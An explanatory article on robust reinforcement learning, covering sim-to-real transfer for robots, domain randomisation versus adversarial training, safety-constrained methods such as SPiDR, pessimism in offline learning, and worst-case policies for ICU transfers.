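Robot designers usually avoid traps by letting the robot learn in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern simulators also compress hours of real-world practice into minutes. But the finished policy has to control a real robot, which never behaves exactly like the simulated one. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

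### From the simulator to the robot

A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and a robot carrying a load is heavier than its simulated model. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also lists sensor noise, slow motor responses and mechanical wear. Commands can also arrive late. With a delay of 80 milliseconds, a humanoid that makes 50 decisions a second is always carrying out the decision it made four steps ago.

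Friction and mass affect the transition probabilities, which an uncertainty set describes. A noisy sensor affects what the policy observes, and a weak motor affects the action the robot carries out. With a delay, the next state depends on earlier commands, so the process is no longer Markov unless the designer adds recent commands to the state.

### Domain randomisation

The usual remedy is to train in many slightly different simulators. Before each practice run, the program draws a list of physical properties, ξ, from a distribution μ that the designer has chosen. The objective is to

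choose π to maximise the average of R(π, P_ξ) over ξ drawn from μ

where P_ξ is the model with those properties. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls this dynamics randomisation when it varies masses, joint friction and contact forces, and visual randomisation when it varies lighting, textures and backgrounds. As *RRLS* (2024) points out, the objective is an average, so domain randomisation doesn't optimise the worst case. It produces an expected-return learner with a probability for each model.

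Suppose a robot can walk fast or slowly, and the fast gait makes it fall on the slipperiest 10% of the simulated floors. The fast gait earns 10 points if the robot stays upright and nothing if it falls, while the slow gait earns 7 points on every floor. Domain randomisation favours the fast gait, which averages 9 points. An adversary that could choose the floor would pick a slippery one, where the fast gait earns nothing, so a robot trained against it would walk slowly.

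Domain randomisation would also favour the slow gait if a fall lost more than 20 points. A policy with memory could do better by taking a few slow steps to test the floor before choosing a gait. As and colleagues note that the best policy under domain randomisation may in general depend on the robot's history.

The designer still has to choose how much to vary each property, just as a worst-case learner's designer has to choose a radius. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested different amounts of randomisation on real racing drones, flying each policy three times for 12 seconds. Performance improved as the randomisation fell from 30% to 10%, but with none, the drone missed the gates. A single policy trained to fly two drones of different sizes got both round the course, slightly more slowly than the specialised policies.

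*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small drone. With little or no randomisation, the drone flew level and stably but was less accurate, mainly in height. Too much randomisation made control much worse. The paper recommends varying the mass, inertia and motor properties by 10% to 20% in either direction.

A designer can't choose the range of randomisation from the training reward. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), the four-legged robot policy with less randomisation learned faster and received more reward in training because its task was easier. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies trained over wide ranges as robust but inefficient, and proposes letting the robot adapt to its actual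 conditions after training.

### A humanoid trained against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network learns to disturb the robot, searching for weaknesses instead of sampling conditions at random. This training can be unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary may learn faster than the robot and apply overly aggressive forces. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) found that policies trained against several adversaries were about as robust as those from domain randomisation. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) found that an ordinary learner often matched or beat adversarially trained ones on a simulated cart balancing a pole.

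Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. Their adversary could alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, commands and joint strength. It earned reward for making the robot tilt, shake or fall, but received a fixed penalty for each time step it attacked. This encouraged it to save its attacks for moments when the robot was vulnerable, such as when it first stepped onto a staircase. The domain randomisation policy trained with the same kinds of disturbance, up to the same limits.

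Each policy then attempted each type of terrain 20 times:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The adversarially trained policy did better on all five terrains. On the stairs it succeeded 17 times, compared with 9 for the other policy. The difference on grass was only 19 successes compared with 16, which could easily be chance. The adversarially trained policy also completed a 48-second dance, while a policy trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds.

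In simulation, the domain randomisation policies succeeded in 94.4% of runs when the disturbances were random and in none when the adversary chose them. The adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7% with adversarial ones. Training with random disturbances may almost never produce a dangerous combination such as a sensor error and a weak joint at the top of a step, which could explain why it was not enough.

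Limiting the adversary's attacks also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained other policies against an adversary that attacked at every step. As the permitted attacks grew stronger, these policies became overcautious, and their performance in undisturbed simulations fell further than that of the domain randomisation policy. Policies trained against the selective adversary lost less performance. But if the adversary was penalised too heavily for attacking, it rarely attacked and the robot learned little from it. The successful method was therefore not a pure worst-case learner, and its designers had to tune how hostile the adversary was.

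### The RobustRLlib benchmark

Studies of single robots are hard to compare because they use different tasks and disturbances. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs many algorithms through the same tests. Its main comparison covers 20, of which it classes 14 as robust and six as standard. The simulated tasks include walking, moving objects, navigating a maze and driving. Half the tests are for algorithms that practise in a simulator, and half are for those that learn only from recorded data.

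Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points, then froze each policy and tested it for 20 episodes in every altered setting of its task. There were 220 such settings across all the tasks and both kinds of algorithm. For three simulated walking or hopping robots, for example, they changed gravity, body proportions and motor strength by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe.

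Returns on different tasks are not comparable, so the benchmark converts them into normalised scores:

score = 100 × (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For the hopping robot, the low reference is −20.27, the return of random actions, and the high reference is 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy. A return of 2,000 therefore scores about 62.

At the mildest level, the robust group's average score was 10.3 points higher than the standard group's. At the most severe level, its lead shrank to 5.1 points, and both groups scored lower. With the recycling robot and the pendulum, by contrast, caution helped more as conditions got worse.

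One likely reason is that the severe tests went well beyond what the robust algorithms were trained to handle. On the walking and hopping tasks, the version of domain randomisation in the main comparison varied gravity, body proportions and motor strength by at most 10% in training. The mildest tests were at the edge of that range, and the most severe were four times as far from normal. A lead can also shrink because all the algorithms are performing badly.

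Part of the lead came from the underlying algorithms rather than the robust additions. Among algorithms that practise in a simulator, the two robust families averaged about 9.5 points more than the standard group. When Chen and colleagues compared robust algorithms with the standard algorithms they were built on, the gains were 5.5 and 6.6 points. Even these gains may be too high, because some adversarial methods trained for about five million steps, while the standard algorithm they were built on trained for only two million.

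### Which methods did best

The benchmark counts methods as "robust" even if they do not optimise for the worst case. These include domain randomisation, which averages over environments, and methods that smooth the policy or enlarge the training data. The robust group's lead of 10.3 points is therefore evidence for preparing a policy for disturbances, but not for maximising the minimum return instead of the average.

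A separate test applied one source of disturbance at a time. Domain randomisation built on SAC, a standard learning algorithm, did best when the dynamics changed, beating the benchmark's versions of Pinto and colleagues' adversarial method, which also targets changes in dynamics. It also did best when commands were delayed, although it was trained only with changes in physical properties such as gravity and motor strength. An adversarial method meant to protect against false sensor readings did best when either the readings or the actions were disturbed.

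A method's stated purpose therefore doesn't reliably predict where it will do best. However, this ranking comes entirely from the hopping robot, and SAC-based algorithms generally scored well on such tasks. The ranking also doesn't contradict the results from the real humanoid, because Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushes the robot's body, while Zhang and colleagues' adversary could attack its sensors, commands and joints, and chose when to do so.

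### Return and safety

High return does not show that a robot is safe. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a robotic arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. A separate cost measured how much the arm strained against its joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. The tests set friction, weights, delays and other properties outside their training ranges.

| Method | Drawer opened | Episodes within the joint-limit budget |
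|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR | 99.6% | 84% |

SPiDR, As and colleagues' method, also trains with domain randomisation and maximises average reward, but it limits the cost. The domain randomisation policy had no such limit, so nothing in its training protected the joints. The comparison therefore shows that measuring return alone can miss unsafe behaviour, but not that averaging causes it.

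Maximising the worst-case return wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose that under the least favourable model, policy A earns 100 points at a joint cost of 30, and policy B earns 95 points at a cost of 15. If the reward ignores the joints, a worst-case learner chooses A. A designer can instead state the limit separately:

choose π to maximise R(π, P) subject to C(π, P) ≤ d

where C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. With a budget of 20, only B is allowed, and this would remain true if A earned 1,000 points. Subtracting a fixed price for joint strain from the reward works differently. At 1 point per unit of cost, B wins by 80 to 70, but A would win if it earned 1,000.

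Constraints can also be robust, in which case the learner maximises the lowest return across the uncertainty set while keeping the highest cost across the set within the budget. As and colleagues note that the worst model for reward may not be the worst for cost, which makes the problem harder. For example, a stiff drawer might be hardest to open, while a loose one might let the arm swing into its joint limits.

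A policy can keep its expected cost within the budget and still exceed the budget in many episodes. If half the episodes have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 38, the average is 19, which is within a budget of 20, but half the episodes exceed it. A designer who can't accept that has to limit either the probability of exceeding the budget or a risk measure such as CVaR.

### Pessimistic costs on real robots

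When As and colleagues added a cost constraint to domain randomisation, the average cost stayed within the budget in simulation. The same policies exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1.

The average can be too optimistic because it gives little weight to the worst models and none to problems the simulator leaves out. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. SPiDR therefore adds a penalty to the cost of each action:

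training cost = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

Here c(s, a) is the ordinary cost, λ sets the amount of pessimism, and v(s, a) is the variance of several randomised simulators' predictions of the next state, summed over the parts of the state. If the predictions spread five times as widely, the penalty is 25 times as large. The robot thus learns to avoid movements whose results depend heavily on friction or other uncertain properties. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within its budget, and training took only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomisation.

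SPiDR stayed within the budget on both real robots. Its caution also improved performance on the race car, because the domain randomisation policy often overshot the target and SPiDR's slower driving did not. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of performance when they moved from the simulator to the robot. The tests were small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

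SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the sim-to-real gap, which nobody can measure without data from the real robot. SPiDR instead bases the penalty on how much simulators disagree. If every simulator leaves out the same motor delay, they may all agree on a wrong prediction, and the penalty will be small. SPiDR may also penalize a movement that is safe in reality because the simulators disagree about it.

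### Delay and combined shifts

A balancing robot can be very sensitive to short delays. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, delaying a hopping robot's commands by just one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) cut its score by about two-thirds. Only changes in the robot's dynamics lowered the score more. They explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall, not just slow down. When commands to a simulated G1 humanoid arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies that scored highest under other disturbances kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR had the best survival rate under delay.

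Several things can go wrong on a real robot at once. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest robust method trained in a simulator and their strongest trained on recorded data under combined disturbances. For the hopping robot, these included changes in friction, weight and motor strength, sudden pushes, noisy motors and delay. For an arm pushing an object, they included noisy sensors and an irregular control rate. Both methods scored less than half their normal level, and the combination reduced performance more than any single disturbance did.

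The hopping robot's result is more informative than the arm's. The hopping robot's parts varied in weight by less than 20% in either direction, which is plausible for a real machine. Each part of the arm could weigh anywhere from 3% to 32 times its normal weight, and few policies could be expected to work across that range.

The size of a change is also a poor measure of the harm it does. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls two robotic arms from camera images and had learned to insert a battery into a computer mouse. They scored how closely the model's movements followed a recorded demonstration. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but reduced the score to a third of normal, while a change in brightness altered the images seven times as much and barely lowered the score. A designer who set a radius by how much the image changes would therefore protect the robot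 against the wrong changes.

### Simulated rankings and real robots

RobustRLlib's tests all take place in simulation, though Chen and colleagues used measurements from real hardware to set some of the disturbances for the two-armed robot. The tests show which policies can handle the disturbances that programmers thought to include, but not how often a robot will encounter each one. Laixi Shi is an author of both the benchmark and SPiDR, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

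Rankings from simulation may not hold on a real robot. As and colleagues also tested RAMU, a robust method that uses pessimistic estimates of both reward and cost. It did about as well as SPiDR on several simulated tasks, although it exceeded the cost budget in a simulated race-car test that included some effects missing from the training simulator. On the real Go1, RAMU followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings, so tuning might have improved its results.

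## Should a learner that has only past records be cautious?

Hospitals and businesses often have no simulator they can trust, and they can't experiment freely on patients or customers. But they do have records of past decisions and their results. Offline reinforcement learning finds a policy from a fixed set of such records, without further experiments.

### Why rarely recorded actions look good

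Suppose a clinic's records cover ten treatments for the same illness. It gave the usual treatment to 1,000 patients, of whom 600 recovered, and each of the other nine to only four patients. In truth, the usual treatment works for 60% of patients and each of the others works for 50%.

With only four patients per rare treatment, luck strongly affects the estimated recovery rates. Each rare treatment has a 31% chance of having cured at least three of its four patients, and one that did will look better than the usual treatment. The chance that at least one of the nine did so is about 97%. A learner that maximises the estimated recovery rate will therefore almost always recommend a rare treatment, with an estimated rate of 75% or 100% when the true rate is 50%.

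Each estimate is correct on average, and the error comes from picking the highest of many noisy estimates. A learner that could act would soon correct its estimate, because the treatment would fail for half of the next patients, but an offline learner gets no new data. In tasks with several steps, the error also spreads, because Q-learning values an action by the highest estimate in the state it leads to.

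More records help only if they include the actions that were rarely tried. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out. A risk-averse operator replaces it early, so the records contain almost nothing about running an old machine, however many years they cover. If the operator likes risk, the records instead lack examples of early replacement.

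### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, also called conservatism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes its strict form as the worst-case learner's objective, with an uncertainty set that contains every model consistent with the records. Such a set allows little uncertainty about common actions and much more about rare ones. In the clinic, Hoeffding intervals that hold for all ten treatments at once with 95% confidence put the usual treatment's recovery rate at 54.5% or more, while a treatment that cured all four of its patients could have a rate as low as 13%. A worst-case learner therefore recommends the usual treatment.

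Finding the exact minimum is rarely practical with neural networks, so most methods approximate it with a penalty. A common one trains an ensemble, which is a group of models fitted to the same records, and scores each action by

estimated reward − λ × disagreement among the models

where λ sets the amount of pessimism. Suppose three models value a rare action at 9, 6 and 3 points and a common one at 5.1, 5 and 4.9. The averages are 6 and 5, so a learner with no penalty takes the rare action. If the standard deviation measures disagreement and λ is 1, the scores become about 3.6 and 4.9, and the learner takes the common action. It does so whenever λ is above about 0.42. Other methods skip λ and use the lowest estimate in the ensemble, which here is 3 for the rare action and 4.9 for the common one.

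Both shortcuts work only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. The penalty SPiDR used on robots had the same weakness. Pessimism also makes the learner pass over excellent actions that are missing from the records.

### Improving on the current policy

A high worst-case return may not be what a manager wants to know about. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that managers don't usually allow an untested policy without some guarantee of how it compares with the one in use. They call a policy safe if it performs at least as well as the current policy under the true model. Their learner looks for the largest improvement it can guarantee:

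choose π to maximise the minimum, over P, of R(π, P) − R(π₀, P)

where π₀ is the current policy. Savage's minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for each model, whereas this rule compares it with the policy already in use. The current policy scores exactly zero, so the best score is never negative. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the learner's choice is safe. When no policy can guarantee an improvement, the learner can simply keep the current one.

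Earlier methods judged the new and current policies separately, accepting the new one only if its lowest return over the set of models was at least as high as the current one's highest. Petrik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step task. The effects of the first step are known, and the new policy earns 1 point more at that step. At the second step, both policies take the same action, which gains or loses 10 points depending on the model.

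| | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The separate test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy. It is so strict that it would also reject the current policy as a replacement for itself. The two numbers come from different models, only one of which can be true, and the new policy is better by one point under either model.

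Comparing the two lowest returns isn't safe in general, although it would give the right answer here, where they are −9 and −10. Suppose the current policy earns 10 points under one model and 2 under another, while a new policy earns 3 under both. An ordinary worst-case learner would switch to the new policy because its worst case is better, but the switch loses 7 points if the first model is true.

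Judging both policies under the same model also lets the learner change its behaviour in only some states. Many earlier methods either adopted or rejected a new policy as a whole. Petrik and colleagues' learner can depart from current practice where the records are good enough to show a gain, and follow current practice everywhere else.

Sometimes the best guaranteed improvement on the current policy requires choosing between alternatives at random. In another of their examples, the current policy earns 2 points under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 under both. Each alternative improves on the current policy under only one of the models, so neither guarantees any improvement. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, half a point more than the current policy under each model. An ordinary worst-case learner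 would choose the second alternative instead, because it guarantees 2 points and the coin toss guarantees an average of only 1.5.

However, finding the best policy by this rule is NP-hard, even when the set is rectangular by state and action. Petrik and colleagues' approximation assumes that the records describe the current policy's own actions perfectly. The current policy's return is then a fixed number, and maximising the improvement becomes an ordinary worst-case problem. The assumption is often reasonable, because the current policy usually generated the records, but safety is no longer guaranteed if it is false.

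They tested the approximation on a simulated website, where the states combined a customer's progress through the site with the customer's satisfaction. The current policy was the one that would be best if satisfaction were ignored. With few records, the approximation improved on the current policy by much more than the separate test did, while the expected-return policy could be much worse than the current one. The approximation worked even though the records came from random actions, so the current policy's actions were no better documented than any others. It also did best in most cases on a second problem, deciding when to buy and sell electricity with a battery, though that result averages only five runs.

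Petrik and colleagues also prove how much return a policy can lose by comparison with the best policy for the true model. For an expected-return policy, their bound depends on the largest error in any state and action, including ones that a good policy would never visit. For the safe policy, it depends on the average errors along the paths that the best policy and the current policy take. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, average errors of 0.01 on both paths limit the loss to 3.6 points. A single error of 1 somewhere else raises the expected-return policy's bound to 180, which is useless because no two returns can differ by more than 20. (An error here is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities.)

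### Averaging over models and adapting

Ni and colleagues doubt that offline learners should be pessimistic as a rule. Their learner, NEUBAY, is an expected-return learner because it maximises the average of R(π, P) over a posterior, a probability distribution over models given the records. Its policy also has memory, so it can learn during use which models were wrong.

In a case like the clinic's, the memory matters more than the averaging. Under a uniform prior, four recoveries out of four still give an estimated recovery rate of 83%, so a Bayesian learner would try that treatment too. But it would return to the usual treatment if the results were poor.

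Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that lasts 100 pulls. The first arm gives 1 point half the time, and the records contain no pulls of the second arm. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic learner pulls the first arm every time, however good the second arm is. The Bayesian learner tries the second arm and then settles on the better arm. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic learner when the second arm was bad and clearly better when it was good.

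A rough calculation shows why trying the second arm is attractive. Suppose the learner needs ten pulls to judge it. If that arm yields a point 20% of the time, the trial loses about 3 points out of an expected 50. If it yields a point 80% of the time, the learner gains about 30. The trial risks little because a bad pull can lose no more than a point. The risk would be much greater in Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit, where a pull could lose 1,000 points, or in a hospital, where trying an unrecorded treatment could harm a patient.

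Without a penalty, overestimated values become a problem again. A learner usually values an action by simulating a few steps in its model, adding up the rewards, and then adding its current value estimate for the state where it stopped. Most of the overestimation comes from that final estimate. Ni and colleagues simulate many more steps, so that discounting shrinks the estimate's weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the final estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 5% after 300.

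Small prediction errors build up over long imagined runs, so NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 models and ends a run when their predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. It also limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. NEUBAY therefore still limits its reliance on its models outside the range of the records, but it doesn't assume that whatever lies there is bad. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs much sooner, by setting the limit at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on one group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the learner badly overestimated its returns.

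### How well averaging works

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 sets of records, all from simulated robots. The scores are normalised in the same way as RobustRLlib's.

| Benchmark | Sets of records | NEUBAY | Best rival average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

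The last two rows compare NEUBAY with the best rival that also learns a model. NEUBAY trailed on all four averages, narrowly on the first and by a wide margin on the last. It had the best average on 7 of the 33 individual sets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues call it competitive with the leading pessimistic methods, which is a fair description of the first row but overstates the result in the fourth.

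The results depended heavily on what the records contained:

- When the recorded behaviour was poor, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 sets.
- When it was fairly good and moderately varied, NEUBAY was among the best on 5 of 7.
- When it was fairly good but narrow, NEUBAY was among the best on only 3 of 15.

This is consistent with the bandit example. A learner gains from choosing different actions if the recorded behaviour was poor, because copying it guarantees little. If the recorded behaviour was good and rarely varied, the learner has little reason to depart from it and little information about the results of other actions.

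Comparing different algorithms can't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. Ni and colleagues therefore also added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same.

| Penalty weight λ | D4RL walking and hopping | NeoRL walking and hopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

On average, a light penalty made no difference on the first benchmark and lowered scores somewhat on the second, while heavy penalties lowered scores on both. Some sets of records still gained a lot from a penalty. On one set of fairly good records from the hopping robot, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Each set that benefited needed a different λ. In the maze, where the records were also narrow, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four tasks where NEUBAY scored at all.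 Narrow records are a reason to consider a penalty, but they don't guarantee that it will help.

Adaptation during use helped less than one would expect from the bandit, and memory was essential only in the maze. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory and retuned it, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 75.8, but the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8.

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each set of records by running the finished policies in the true environment, and they report the best results. This is common practice, and their rivals did the same, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a hospital with only records can't choose its settings that way, so it could expect worse results from any of these methods. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for poor or moderately varied records where the policy may adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety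 is critical.

### A smaller worst case

Chenreddy and Delage keep the worst case but make it less extreme. They start from SAC-N, which trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lowest estimate for each. These lowest estimates can come from different networks, so the combination may not match the estimates of any single network. A rectangular uncertainty set similarly combines bad outcomes that could not occur together.

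Suppose one network estimates the value of action A at 10 and action B at 2, while another estimates them at 2 and 10. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action, so it gives a value of 2 to both actions and to a policy that chooses between them by coin toss. But that policy is worth 6 under either network's estimates. Chenreddy and Delage's learner, ERSAC, takes the lowest value of the whole policy over a set of value estimates, and it can use sets that account for how the estimates for different actions are related. One such set contains every mixture of the networks' estimates and gives the coin-toss policy a value of 6. Another is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that covers 90% of the estimates and leaves out the most extreme.

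They tested these sets on records from operators with different attitudes to risk. A score of 100 represents a reference policy, which is the best possible policy in RiverSwim and machine replacement. The table shows the results for the smallest datasets, averaged over those attitudes.

| Task | SAC-N | ERSAC, 90% ellipsoid | Policy that generated the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 90 | 93 |
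| RiverSwim (swimming against a current) | 47 | 60 | 5 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 69 | 97 | 89 |

The shape of the set matters most when records are scarce. The ellipsoid beat SAC-N on all four tasks, but with a hundred times as many records, the gap was at most 1 point on three tasks and 6 points on LunarLander.

In two of the four tasks, though, both learners did worse than the policy that generated the records. Pessimism about returns doesn't protect against that, because the learner never compares its policy with the old one. Petrik and colleagues' rule makes that comparison, and a manager would most want it when there are few records.

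Chenreddy and Delage agree with Ni and colleagues that crude pessimism wastes return. Chenreddy and Delage respond by making the set smaller and better shaped, while Ni and colleagues drop the minimum altogether. They use different benchmarks and don't test against each other, so their scores don't show which method is better. ERSAC's policy responds only to the present state, so it can't try an unrecorded action, remember the result and adjust. ERSAC seems the more natural choice when the policy must stay fixed during use, and NEUBAY when a few bad trials are acceptable.

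### Transfers to intensive care

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, compare expected-return and worst-case policies for deciding whether to move ward patients to intensive care before they deteriorate. A ward patient may suddenly "crash" and need an emergency transfer. Patients moved earlier typically do better, but each early transfer takes up a scarce bed.

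The records cover 296,381 stays at 21 hospitals in northern California run by Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider. Grand-Clément and colleagues narrowed these to 174,632, mainly by restricting the study to medical patients who arrived through the emergency department. A computer program estimated each patient's risk of deteriorating every six hours, and the researchers divided these estimates into ten levels of severity.

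In the single-patient model, the hospital decides every six hours whether to transfer the patient. If it waits, the patient may move to another level, crash, recover and go home, or die. Recovery on the ward earns 5,000 points, recovery after an early transfer 3,800, and recovery after a crash 3,200, while a death earns between 200 and 600. Recovery after an early transfer earns less than recovery on the ward to account for the bed the transferred patient uses.

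In the records, 47.6% of patients who crashed died, compared with 0.09% of those transferred early. At these rates, an early transfer is worth about 3,797 points and a crash about 1,867. If recovery and a crash were the only possible outcomes in the next six hours, an early transfer would be better when the chance of a crash was above about 38.4%. An expected-return policy that estimated the chance at 38% would therefore wait, while a worst-case policy that allowed for 39% would transfer the patient.

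Under fairly general conditions, both kinds of policy transfer every patient at or above a certain level. That threshold was level 6 for the expected-return policy and level 5 for the worst-case policy, so the worst-case policy transfers more patients. The threshold moved for all three uncertainty sets tested, including two in which a few shared factors link the errors, even though the statistical margins on the transition probabilities were only about 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

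Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, in their model, the worst-case threshold is never the higher of the two, because only what happens on the ward is uncertain. The worst case can make waiting more dangerous, but the value of an early transfer is fixed. If the benefit of a transfer were also uncertain, a worst-case policy might transfer fewer patients. This matters because the patients who crashed and those whom doctors moved early may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their death rates doesn't measure how many lives early transfers save.

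The thresholds also depend heavily on the rewards, which Grand-Clément and colleagues chose. They don't recommend level 5. They use the single-patient model mainly to find unfavourable transition probabilities, which they then feed into a simulation of a whole hospital with limited intensive-care beds. Small unfavourable changes in the probabilities noticeably worsened mortality, length of stay and bed occupancy in that simulation. An ordinary sensitivity analysis, which varies the probabilities at random, can miss such changes.

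Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that transferring the patients with the highest severity scores could reduce mortality and shorten stays without filling many more intensive-care beds, even in the worst case. But a policy that is cautious for one patient may still be risky for the hospital. Their paper cites earlier simulations by Hu and colleagues in which overly aggressive transfers raised occupancy considerably, and other research links crowded units to worse outcomes.

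All these effects come from models fitted to past records, not from a trial in which hospitals followed the policies. The simulation also moves patients as soon as they reach the threshold, whereas doctors would first examine them and might decide against a transfer. The simulated mortality rate on the ward was 1.93%, close to the 2.2% in the records. This agreement supports the simulation's description of the ward under past practice, but not its predictions for a policy the hospitals have never used.
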